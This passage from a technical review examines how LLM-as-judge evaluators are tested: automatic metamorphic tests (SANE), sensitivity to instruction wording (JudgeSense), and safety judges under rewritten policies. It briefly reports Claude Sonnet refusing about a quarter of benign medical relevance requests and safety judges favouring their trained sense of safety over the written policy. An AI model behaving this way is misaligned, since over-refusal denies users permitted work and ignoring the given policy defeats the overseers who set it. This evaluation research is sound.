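An overall grade is harder to test than a single criterion because the same change can improve a text on one criterion and worsen it on another. Adding a detail to a summary may improve coverage but harm concision, and the instruction to "rate the quality of this summary" doesn't specify which matters more. Scoring each criterion separately avoids this problem and allows more precise tests. If a tester runs all the paragraphs of a NAPLAN essay together, the mark for paragraphing should not rise, and the mark for spelling should not change. If a judge lowers both, it is letting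 the paragraphing affect its mark for spelling.

It is relatively easy to decide that spacing should not affect a harm score. Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous with extra blank lines, so the lower results for format tests on HarmBench are better evidence of a fault than any of the results on PERSUADE, even though the sample is small. Shortening the instructions might remove the step that made them usable, so that change could reasonably alter the score.

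### How SANE designs its tests

A person could fill in a table like this by hand for every new judge, but SANE, which came out in October 2026, uses an AI agent instead. The agent reads the description of the judge's criterion, the code that runs the judge, the form of its output and some sample texts. It also has six general requirements that apply to every judge, including repeatability, robustness and monotonicity, which means that a text with more of whatever the judge measures should not get a lower score.

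The agent first lists the capabilities that the criterion calls for. It then works out what the general requirements imply for each capability and writes recipes, each describing a change to the text and how the scores before and after it should relate. Finally, it applies each recipe to the sample texts to produce test cases.

*SANE* gives an example for a toxicity judge. One capability that the agent identified is recognising toxicity without swear words. It took a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a remark that the local association works at the level of a daycare room, so anything sent to it should be in very large print, with pictures. The relation is

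s(insulting version) ≥ s(neutral version) − ε,

where s is the toxicity score and ε is a small allowance for randomness.

The change is well chosen, and a fixed list would probably not contain it. But the relation is too weak to test the capability, because a judge that misses the insult entirely will give both versions the same low score and pass. To fail that judge, the test would have to require a minimum increase in the score, and someone would have to decide how much more toxic the insult makes the text.

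### Three validity questions

An automatically written test can go wrong at several points, and SANE checks three of them separately.

Each test depends on an expectation about how a change should affect the score, and that expectation has to fit the criterion. A test that expects messy layout to leave a professionalism score unchanged does not meet this condition. The edited text also has to make the intended change, which it fails to do if a model is supposed to shorten a summary without losing facts but leaves out a date. Finally, the expectation has to apply to the particular case. Adding a detail should normally raise a coverage score, but not if the summary already includes that detail.

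The RAND researchers had trouble using GPT-4o to edit the AgentHarm transcripts. Its safeguards interfered when the task was to add violations, and a person had to alter 14 of the 16 transcripts. When the task was to remove violations, a person had to alter only 2 of the 16.

A test case is valid only if all three answers are yes. Its probability is therefore a product:

P(valid) = P(fits) × P(carried out, if it fits) × P(applies, if it fits and was carried out)

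The SANE researchers compared their tool with the harness on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for both tools from the same 1,200 example summaries of news stories, media interviews and council meetings. Neither tool had human review, although the harness allows it. The researchers checked ten cases for each recipe that fitted its criterion.

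| | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes that fit the criterion | 108 of 133 (0.812) | 25 of 35 (0.714) |
| Text carries out the change | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Relation applies to the case | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The product is 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57 for SANE and 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986 ≈ 0.61 for the harness, so a test from SANE was slightly less likely to be valid. The harness's 35 recipes are seven recipes each applied to all five judges, and ten of those applications didn't suit the criterion. SANE's recipes suited the criterion more often, but the same model had more trouble carrying them out, probably because a recipe like "belittle the association without swearing" is harder to follow than "add blank lines".

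Asking whether the relation applies to the case removed almost nothing. The question may rarely matter once the text follows a suitable recipe, or the model answering the questions may seldom have answered no to this one after answering yes to the other two.

That model was GPT-5.2. It answered each question in three separate runs, and the majority answer was final. This reduces randomness but not errors that the model makes every time, and the researchers acknowledge that human annotators would give an independent estimate of those errors. Many of the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand were false alarms, which shows that the risk is real. Having humans certify every test case would be safer but would give up much of the speed that makes an automatic tool attractive.

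### More tests or better tests

The researchers count a recipe and its cases as a validated test family if at least six of the ten cases are valid. SANE produced 77 such families, 3.7 times as many as the harness, which produced 21. The success rates were about the same, at 58% of candidates for SANE and 60% for the harness, so SANE produced more families because it proposed 3.8 times as many recipes.

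SANE's lead shrinks to 22 families against the harness's 14 if all ten cases must be valid. Many of SANE's recipes therefore worked most of the time, but not reliably.

Variety is still useful, because SANE's validated tests found faults in all five judges, while the harness's found none in the professionalism and toxicity judges. Thirty-one of SANE's families found at least one fault, compared with 10 of the harness's. However, the harness had a slightly higher share of validated families that found faults, at 48% against 40%. For coherence, three of the harness's four families found faults, compared with four of SANE's eleven. Under the strictest standard, eight of SANE's families found faults, compared with seven of the harness's.

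SANE would therefore be somewhat useful to a developer testing a toxicity judge, but the count of faults should be read cautiously. A family counts as having found a fault if even one of its cases is violated. Each judge also scored each text only once, so some violations may be random variation that exceeds the allowance ε.

### Ranking judges by pass rate

*SANE* checks whether pass rates can identify the better judge by ranking 11 models as judges of faithfulness in two ways. The first ranking uses each judge's AUROC on 777 examples from FaithBench, a collection of summaries that people had labelled for unsupported claims. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen faithful summary a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The second ranking uses the share of valid faithfulness tests that each judge passed.

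Spearman's ρ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. SANE's pass rates had a correlation of 0.852 with the human-label ranking, compared with 0.100 for the harness's. A typical judge was about 1.7 places from its FaithBench rank in SANE's ranking and about 4.2 in the harness's. A random order would put it about 4.5 places away. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 5 because it had written the tests. GPT-5.2, which had validated them, was also not among the 11 judges.

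A random ordering would produce a correlation as strong as SANE's, in either direction, less than 0.2% of the time, so SANE's result is hard to attribute to luck. The harness's correlation is much less certain. With only 11 judges, its rough 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE.

The harness also had fewer cases, 55 against SANE's 165. All 11 judges passed most of the harness's cases, so their pass rates were close together. A judge that would pass 90% of such cases in the long run can easily score 86% or 94% on a sample of 55, and differences of that size can reorder the judges. A fairer comparison, which the paper does not report, would repeatedly draw 55 of SANE's cases at random and measure how far its correlation falls.

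The two sets of tests also differ in how the score should respond to a change. Six of the harness's seven tests that alter the text require the score to stay the same. Many of SANE's tests are directional, meaning that they check how the score moves, as monotonicity requirements do. A directional test for faithfulness might add a claim that the document doesn't support and require that the score not rise. To pass such tests reliably, a judge has to distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones, at least roughly. AUROC on FaithBench measures that ability.

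Invariance tests don't require that skill. A judge that gives every summary the same score passes them all, yet its AUROC is only 0.5, no better than guessing. SANE's strong correlation could therefore come mostly or even entirely from its directional tests, so it isn't evidence that invariance tests alone can identify accurate judges. The harness's weak correlation doesn't prove that they can't, because it rests on so few cases. The researchers could investigate this with the data they already have by ranking the 11 judges once on SANE's invariance tests and once on its directional tests. The paper gives only the combined ranking, and only for faithfulness, so it is also unknown whether pass rates would track human labels for fluency or professionalism.

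## Rewording the judge's instructions

Paraphrasing or lengthening an answer may change the score it deserves. Rewording only the judge's instructions avoids this problem because the texts being judged stay the same. The tester still has to make sure that both versions of the instructions describe the same judging task, which is harder when they include a long safety policy.

Small changes in a prompt can alter how well language models do ordinary tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, and that it largely disappears when an AI judge scores the answers instead. If so, the judge's own sensitivity to wording matters more, because every score depends on the judge.

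### Four calls per item

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks, using 880 items from datasets with human labels. The judge decides whether a statement is factually correct, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the passage more relevant to a query, or picks the better of two chatbot responses. The chatbot task has 130 items and the other three have 250 each.

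Each task has five one-line instructions, and each item uses two of them. One pair for the factuality task reads:

- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The judge gets each instruction twice, so every item takes four calls. (The two tasks that compare texts also use both answer orders, which doubles the number.) The calls give two rates. Agreement across wordings is the share of items on which the two instructions produce the same verdict. Repeat agreement is the share on which the same instruction produces the same verdict twice, averaged over the two instructions. The main measure is

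difference = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

If a judge agrees with itself on 95% of items when nothing changes and on 88% when the wording changes, the difference is −0.07, which is the excess flip rate with its sign reversed. The calculation doesn't use the human labels.

### Why the expected difference is never positive

Take a single item. Let p_k be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under the first wording, and q_k the probability under the second. If the calls are independent, two calls with different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. Two calls with the first wording agree with probability Σ p_k², and two calls with the second with probability Σ q_k². The expected difference is therefore

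Σ p_k q_k − ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Suppose a judge rates a summary 3 in 20% of runs and 4 in 80% under the first wording, but 3 in 60% and 4 in 40% under the second. Agreement across wordings is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. Repeat agreement is 0.68 for the first wording and 0.52 for the second, or 0.60 on average. The difference is −0.16, which matches the formula's −½(0.4² + 0.4²). With only two possible verdicts, the formula reduces to −(p − q)², which matches the excess flip rate for order swaps.

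The derivation works only if the tester runs the judge more than once under each wording. Suppose a judge always answers YES under the first wording and answers YES in 60% of runs under the second. Verdicts agree across wordings 60% of the time, but two runs of the second wording agree only 52% of the time. A tester who used only the second wording as the baseline would conclude that rewording makes the judge 8 percentage points more consistent.

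Since a square can't be negative, the expected difference is zero when the two wordings produce identical probabilities and below zero otherwise, though a measured difference can come out slightly positive by chance. Two different prompts will almost never produce identical probabilities, so a statistical test against zero is uninformative. With enough items, it will reject zero for practically any judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead tested whether the loss of agreement was larger than 0.02, which they chose as the smallest loss worth caring about. For a judge that never varies between identical calls, a loss of 0.02 means that rewording changes one verdict in fifty.

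### Noise can hide the effect of wording

The formula has a less welcome consequence, which is that a noisy judge can look stable. Imagine a judge that answers yes or no and never varies between identical calls, but whose verdict depends on the wording for 20% of items. Its difference is −0.20. Now replace a random 30% of its verdicts with coin tosses:

| | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Difference |
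|---|---|---|---|
| Without coin tosses | 80.0% | 100.0% | −0.200 |
| With coin tosses | 64.7% | 74.5% | −0.098 |

The judge is now worse in every practical respect, yet its apparent sensitivity to wording has halved because the coin tosses move p and q closer together. Squaring magnifies this reduction in the gap.

Something similar happened to Claude Haiku 4.5. Bellibatlu and colleagues called the model directly and also ran it through an agent harness, which is software that operates a model as an agent and chooses settings such as temperature itself. On coherence, agreement across wordings minus repeat agreement was −0.206 for direct calls and −0.124 in the harness. Agreement across wordings in the harness was only 56.0%, and repeat agreement was 68.4%, so nearly a third of the ratings changed even when the prompt stayed the same. Both rates were lower than with direct calls, and the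 gap narrowed because repeat agreement fell about 8 points more. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the harness made the judge less sensitive to wording.

The harness also processed the items in batches, so randomness may not be the only reason for the change. On factuality, Haiku's repeat agreement in the harness was still 91.0%. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest that the harness amplifies a task's existing uncertainty, but they don't claim to have established how.

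They interpret a result only if repeat agreement is at least 0.90. They added this rule after a pilot study in which a wrong setting made the judge so noisy that the effect of wording disappeared, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. The rule excludes six of the 25 judges on coherence, so the average for that task describes only the steadier judges.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found the same masking by changing the temperature. Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 pairs of answers, each in both orders, under 48 wordings of the instructions, with four calls for each combination. The paper's measure of the wording effect is almost the same as the loss in *JudgeSense* averaged over all pairs of wordings, but it combines the two answer orders first.

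| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between identical calls | 35.4% | 0.6% |
| Agreement across wordings | 57% | 71% |
| Wording effect after correcting for noise | 0.011 | 0.054 |

At temperature 0, the judge's verdicts agreed more often across wordings, so a tester who made no repeat calls would conclude that the judge had become less sensitive to wording. But after correction for noise, the wording effect was nearly five times as large.

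Temperature has this effect because a judge acts on a slight preference more consistently at lower temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge picks answer a in 62% of runs under one wording and 38% under another. The wording effect is the square of the difference, 0.24², or about 0.06. At temperature 0.2, the same preferences lead the judge to pick a in 92% and 8% of runs, and the effect rises to about 0.71. A measurement of a judge's sensitivity to wording therefore applies only at the temperature used.

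Leaving out the correction causes the opposite error, making noisy judges look too sensitive to wording. As a check, Feng and colleagues treated identical prompts as if they were different wordings. With two calls each, the uncorrected measure still showed an effect of 0.041, while the corrected one showed −0.005. In another comparison, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before the correction and less sensitive after it. Neither version is enough alone, so a tester should report repeat agreement alongside the difference.

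### Results for 25 judges

These are the average differences in *JudgeSense*, over the judges with a result that met the 0.90 rule:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges | Average difference | Loss reliably above 0.02, judges grouped by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | YES, NO | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A, B | 20 | −0.045 | No, narrowly |
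| Relevance | A, B | 24 | −0.034 | No |

Because these judges rarely varied between identical calls, the factuality figure probably means that rewording reversed about 6% of verdicts and left most of the others unchanged. A shift of 24 percentage points in the probability of YES on every item could produce the same average, but a judge like that would have a repeat agreement of at most 82% and fail the 0.90 rule.

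The last column depends on how much independent evidence the judges provide. The 25 judges come from eight vendors. Alibaba trained seven and Meta four, while Zhipu and Moonshot trained one each. Models from the same vendor tend to share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. Counting the seven Alibaba models as seven independent results therefore overstates the evidence.

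When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated every judge as independent, all four tasks had losses reliably above 0.02. When they grouped the judges by vendor to calculate uncertainty, only coherence and factuality did. Grouping doesn't change the averages in the table, but it increases the uncertainty around them. In the extreme case where all models from a vendor behaved identically, the standard error of an average over all 25 judges would roughly double. Eight vendors is also few for estimating uncertainty this way, so the narrow miss for preference shouldn't carry much weight.

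Sensitivity on coherence varied a lot between judges, with a gap of 0.27 between the most and least sensitive. Model size did not predict stability within a family, but this was based on only two families. The figures for individual judges are fairly rough because in 36 of the 87 usable results, the test was too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one it measured.

### Five levels or two

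Coherence lost about three times as much agreement as factuality, but it was also the only task with five possible verdicts. With more points on the scale, a small shift in ratings can change more verdicts. If a new wording raises a judge's ratings slightly, some will move from 3 to 4 and others from 4 to 5, and each counts as a changed verdict.

To see how much of the gap came from the scale, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into two levels, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. This removed about 59% of the coherence effect, leaving a difference of roughly −0.075. The difference is still the largest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the figure for factuality. A different cut-off might give a different result, since a changed rating now counts only if it crosses the line between 3 and 4.

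The remaining inconsistency may reflect the subject matter. Coherence is a matter of degree, unlike a statement's accuracy, which can be looked up. The instructions also describe only the ends of the scale, "incoherent" and "very coherent". A rubric that defined all five levels might make the ratings steadier, though *JudgeSense* didn't test one.

The small effects on the other tasks are ambiguous for the same reason. Judges may really be stable when they choose between two passages, or the two-letter format may hide shifts that a finer scale would reveal.

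### Correcting for chance

The number of possible verdicts also affects how often two verdicts agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of verdicts would match if the judge kept the same overall mix of verdicts under each wording but distributed them among the items at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here are three invented judges:

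| Verdicts under both wordings | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES on half the items | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| YES on 90% of items | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |
| Five ratings, each on a fifth of items | 85% | 20% | 0.81 |

Raw agreement is 85% in each case. This is unimpressive for the second judge, which gives a YES verdict on almost every item, but better than it looks for the third. If a judge gives every item the same verdict, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined, which is more sensible than a perfect score.

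No judge in *JudgeSense* came close to that. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how varied each judge's verdicts were. The least varied set came from a Mistral model judging preference, and it was about as uneven as a 70/30 split between two letters.

A weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With linear weights on a five-point scale, a change from 4 to 3 counts a quarter as much as a change from 5 to 1. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a weighted kappa to show that most changed coherence ratings moved by a single point. For a developer who averages hundreds of ratings, these small changes are much less alarming than the figure of −0.181 suggests, unless they mostly go in one direction.

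A kappa between two wordings or two judges still needs a baseline from repeat calls. Kappa corrects for an uneven mix of verdicts across items, while repeat calls correct for randomness on each item, and a judge can have either problem without the other. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a weighted kappa of 0.763 between unchanged runs of GPT-4.1, and 0.549 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The disagreement between the two models looks much smaller when 0.549 is compared with 0.763 instead of 1.

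### OpenAI models and longer instructions

*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models. Bellibatlu and colleagues had planned to access the GPT models through a subscription harness, but the harness doesn't show settings such as temperature, and their results for Haiku demonstrate how much a harness can distort the measurement.

Yorke's experiment partly fills this gap. GPT-4.1 compared two fixed answers to each of 500 mathematics and coding prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for ranking chatbots. Yorke ran eight versions of the judge's instructions at least twice each, at temperature 0. Each prompt's outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) combines the verdicts from both answer orders. When Yorke reran the default instructions unchanged, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts.

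| Change to the default instructions | Different outcome from the default | Different outcome when rerun unchanged | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a description of the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Puts accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Asks for the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Puts accuracy first and asks for no reasoning | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

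Yorke calculated the excess as *JudgeSense* does, by subtracting the average of the two versions' rerun rates. For the verdict without reasoning, that is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points. This result depends heavily on the baseline, since using only the default's reruns would give 20.5 points and using only the other version's would give 36.0.

The table doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would respond to a true paraphrase, because these changes go well beyond rewording. Telling a judge to put accuracy first ought to change some verdicts. The version without reasoning also drops the instruction to look for errors, and most of its changed outcomes became ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. Describing the task as coding assistance is closest to a harmless edit, but the description is false for the 247 mathematics prompts, and the excess came mainly from those.

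The rerun rates are more useful. When the instructions asked GPT-4.1 to reason first, 18% to 21% of outcomes changed on an unchanged rerun, compared with 2% to 7% when they asked only for the verdict. The judges in *JudgeSense* were probably unusually steady, because they gave only a label and the researchers suppressed reasoning where they could. GPT-4.1 with the default Arena-Hard instructions had a repeat agreement of 78.8%, which would be too noisy to interpret under the 0.90 rule. Many judges in practical use also reason before they answer, so their developers may need several runs per item to measure sensitivity to wording.

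Most of this does not show up in overall scores. Putting accuracy first moved the score by only half a point out of 100, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Changes that cancel out are fine for ranking two chatbots, but they are a problem for anyone who uses the individual verdicts as training data. The unstable verdicts were mostly close calls. When the default instructions produced an exact tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when one answer won by a wide margin.

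Yagubyan also tested two small GPT judges with two prompts on ten questions, running each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict changed between prompts in a quarter of cases. Yagubyan calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but the second adds step-by-step instructions. Ten questions are also too few for a precise estimate.

### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the software, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. In every comparison of two texts, the correct one came first, so nobody could tell a perfect judge from one that always answered A. Twelve of the thirteen judges answered A every time, under every wording of the instructions, and so earned perfect scores for consistency.

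The withdrawn paper reports that eleven judges still always chose A in a rerun with about half the pairs swapped, and it attributes this to position bias. That result is hard to reconcile with the rebuilt benchmark, where several of the same models regularly chose both letters.

Another fault was in the factuality instructions. Four of the five asked whether a response was accurate, but the other asked whether it contained errors, so YES meant the opposite. A judge that answered both kinds correctly appeared to contradict itself. Five instructions make ten pairs, and four of those include the reversed one, so a consistent judge would seem to change its verdict on 40% of items if all pairs were equally common. The measured rate was close to 37% for all thirteen judges. Models that differ in size and training are unlikely to share one error rate, so the researchers suspected the instruction.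 They removed the affected pairs, and the rebuilt version contains no reversed questions.

The rebuild also had faults before release, and the checks then in place missed all of them. At one point the software assigned instructions in a rotation that matched the alternation of correct and incorrect statements, so the pair of instructions revealed the answer. Some chatbot responses counted as better in one comparison and worse in another, so a consistent judge would have been marked wrong on nearly half the preference items.

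Bellibatlu and colleagues now also test crude rules that ignore what the texts mean. Always answering A is right exactly 50% of the time, and choosing the longer text is right 48% of the time on relevance and 51% on preference. Choosing the passage that shares more words with the query is right 54% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance. These checks support the accuracy figures more than the consistency figures, because any fixed rule is perfectly consistent.

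### Whether the instructions are equivalent

All the *JudgeSense* results depend on the two instructions in each pair having the same meaning. An automated check confirms that both instructions allow the same verdicts, neither reverses the question, both use the vocabulary of their task, and they aren't near-copies. The check doesn't establish that their meanings match, and no independent rater, human or model, scored the pairs. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies combining verdicts over several wordings, used variants its researchers had validated.

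The factuality pair quoted above seems to preserve meaning, since "accurate" and "factually correct" are nearly synonymous here. The preference instructions are more debatable, because one uses "better" and another uses "stronger", which a reader might take to mean more forcefully argued.

Instructions can also differ in how strictly they require a particular format. Two of the relevance instructions don't strictly require a one-letter answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33% of the outputs were unusable under one half of the pairs and 12% under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unusable output as a disagreement, so Sonnet's difference of −0.158 on relevance mostly can't reflect a change in judgment. Sonnet also refused about a quarter of the relevance requests, which concern medical topics, while Haiku refused none. The researchers leave refusals out of the calculation because a judge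 that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Sonnet's repeat agreement on relevance was only 0.789, so the 0.90 rule excludes this result from the average.

The design can't identify which instructions cause verdicts to change. Each item appears with only one of the ten possible pairs, so a pair may have many changed verdicts only because it was assigned harder items. Using all five instructions on every item would solve this, but it would require ten calls per item instead of four.

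Checking equivalence would take much less work, because the wording of an instruction doesn't depend on the item. There are only forty pairs to read, ten for each task. In the withdrawn version, two annotators had approved all 500 published combinations of item and instructions and never chose "unsure". A better check would have several people rate the forty pairs without seeing the results. It would also include some pairs that differ in meaning on purpose, to test whether the raters notice.

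## Rewriting a safety policy without changing what it forbids

A judge's instructions are longer and harder to rephrase without changing their meaning when they contain a policy that the judge has to enforce. In *Beyond Accuracy: Policy Invariance as a Reliability Test for LLM Safety Judges*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a safety policy and a trajectory, a record of what users asked an AI agent to do and what it did, and then answer "safe" or "unsafe". They rewrote the policy and left the trajectory unchanged. They also showed their human raters some rewrites whose meaning they had deliberately changed, a check that *JudgeSense* lacked.

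The base policy lists six grounds for an unsafe verdict, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorisation. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 trajectories from two benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each judged 200, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 were usable. The current version of the paper adds a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, which judged 200. Every judge ran at temperature 0, three times with the base policy and once with each of five rewrites.

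### Certifying that two policies are equivalent

Three of the rewrites should leave every verdict unchanged. One changes the syntax, for example from active to passive voice. Another replaces words with synonyms. The third moves exceptions to the front, so that a rule starts with the cases where an action is allowed.

The appendix applies each to a sample clause:

- Original: "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."
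- With synonyms: "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent."

Three annotators compare the original with the rewrite on six dimensions, and rate each as preserved, weakened or broken:

- force, or how strongly the rule binds ("must not" and "is prohibited from" are equally strong)
- scope, or which behaviour the rule covers
- exceptions, and what triggers them
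- burden of proof, or who has to justify the action
- the default verdict when the facts are uncertain
- the severity an action must reach to count as unsafe

A rewrite passes only if all three annotators rate all six as preserved. If a rewrite fails, the same model writes another until one passes.

The sample clause shows how hard it is to reword a policy without changing its meaning. "Private" and "confidential" cover different information, since a home address is often not confidential and a trade secret is not private. Authorisation can come from an employer or a court, while consent normally comes from the person concerned. A careful lawyer would probably mark both the scope and the exceptions as changed, though the paper presents the two versions as equivalent.

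On the first attempt, 97% of the equivalent rewrites passed, but the annotators also rated all six dimensions as preserved in 30% of the near-equivalent rewrites, which were meant to fail. The near-equivalent rewrites either weaken the rule's force, from "must not" to "should avoid", or describe safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, which can change the verdict a reader would give by default. Either the model often failed to make the intended change or the annotators often missed it. If the annotators missed it, they could also have missed small shifts in meaning in the equivalent rewrites, which makes the 97% pass rate less reassuring.

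It is also unclear how many rewrites the annotators read. Weng and colleagues report 500 annotated pairs and say every rewrite in the main analysis was certified. But they generated three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 trajectories, which makes 1,500 rewrites. Both statements can be true only if many trajectories shared a rewrite.

### Excess flips by judge and rewrite

After the first column, the table gives excess flip rates, with disagreement between identical runs already subtracted:

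| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three equivalent rewrites | Weaker force | Safe behaviour first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | −2.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
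| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 9.1% for equivalent rewrites, but the table reaches 10.4%. The 9.1% is DeepSeek's result for moving exceptions to the front. The paper discusses that rewrite at length as the judges' common weakness, and the abstract's maximum seems to come from that discussion. For Gemini, though, changing the syntax had a larger effect.

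Across the three equivalent rewrites combined, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini had excess flip rates reliably above zero. Only Gemini's rate exceeded 5%, the threshold Weng and colleagues had set in advance as large enough to matter in practice. Gemini's figure excludes 153 rewrites for which it returned malformed output, and counting each of those as a flip raises its rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

The subtraction probably removes too much for the noisier judges. The paper defines each trajectory's anchor verdict as the majority verdict from the three runs with the base policy, and appears to count flips against it. A majority verdict varies less than the verdict from a single run. Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" in 90% of runs, whatever the wording. Two runs disagree 18% of the time, but a new run disagrees with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. A rewrite with no effect would then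 have an excess flip rate of about −6 points.

One sign of this is GPT-5.4-mini's excess of −2.9% on the R-Judge trajectories (95% interval −5.0% to −0.7%), since rewording is unlikely to have made the judge steadier. Measuring repeat runs only under the original policy could also push the figure below zero. When a judge is nearly certain on each trajectory, comparing with the majority halves the flips caused by randomness alone. In that case GPT-5.6-sol's excess would be about 2.4% rather than −0.8%, so its apparent immunity to rewording is less certain than the table suggests.

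### Why the test needs a change that matters

A judge that ignores the policy and relies on its own idea of safety passes every equivalence test, so a tester also has to change what the policy requires and check that the verdicts change to match.

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to classify user requests with and without a written definition of safety, and accuracy was about the same either way. The researchers then changed the definition, in one case making any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, though following the new definitions would have required changing more than 15%.

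The judges probably understood the definitions but put more weight on what their training had taught them to call unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe.

Weng and colleagues ran their version of this test with a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six categories. The strict policy forbids sharing user data unless the user has explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, sharing is unsafe if the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. When in doubt, the judge must answer "unsafe" under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. Switching from strict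 to lenient should therefore turn unsafe verdicts into safe ones and not the reverse.

Five judges each evaluated 200 trajectories under both policies. Switching policies changed between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

This response is much stronger than the one Alloula and colleagues found, perhaps because telling a judge how to resolve its doubts doesn't contradict its training in the way that declaring all mentions of self-harm safe does. Getting the direction of the change right almost every time is also an easy standard to meet, since a judge could do it by reading only the sentence about what to do when in doubt.

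### The right direction on the wrong cases

Human labels allow a more demanding test. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduced ASSEBench in *AgentAuditor*. Their experts labelled each trajectory safe or unsafe and flagged borderline ones, which they then labelled again, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if its strict and lenient labels match and ambiguous if they differ. They describe ambiguous cases as ones on which informed annotators disagree, but the labels reflect two standards, not two people's opinions.

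By these labels, a switch from strict to lenient should change the verdict on every ambiguous case and on no clear one. The judges' results were very different:

| Judge | All changed verdicts | Changed on 150 clear cases | Changed on 50 ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
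| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Since a quarter of the cases were ambiguous, a judge that followed the labels would have changed 25% of its verdicts. Claude changed 47 verdicts that should have stayed the same and kept 33 that should have changed, even though its overall rate of 32% was close to 25%. Only Gemini distinguished the ambiguous cases from the rest by more than chance could easily explain.

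The comparison isn't entirely fair to the judges, because the annotators did not use these two policies. The policies may be further apart than the annotators' two standards, in which case some verdicts on clear cases should change, though nobody knows how many. The paper says that the response should be proportional to the change in the policy, but it scores only the direction of the response.

A different benchmark, *FlexGuard* (2026), checks whether safety classifiers give correct verdicts at each of three levels of strictness. Qwen3Guard did best at classifying prompts under the strict level. Its F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was 19.2% lower under the loose level, even though the researchers had adjusted its cutoff separately for each level. GPT-5's score differed by more than 8% between its best and worst levels. A judge can therefore become more lenient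 when the policy loosens and still apply the looser policy badly.

### Can judges tell the two kinds of change apart?

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Their own numbers contradict this. The next table subtracts each judge's disagreement between identical runs from both kinds of change:

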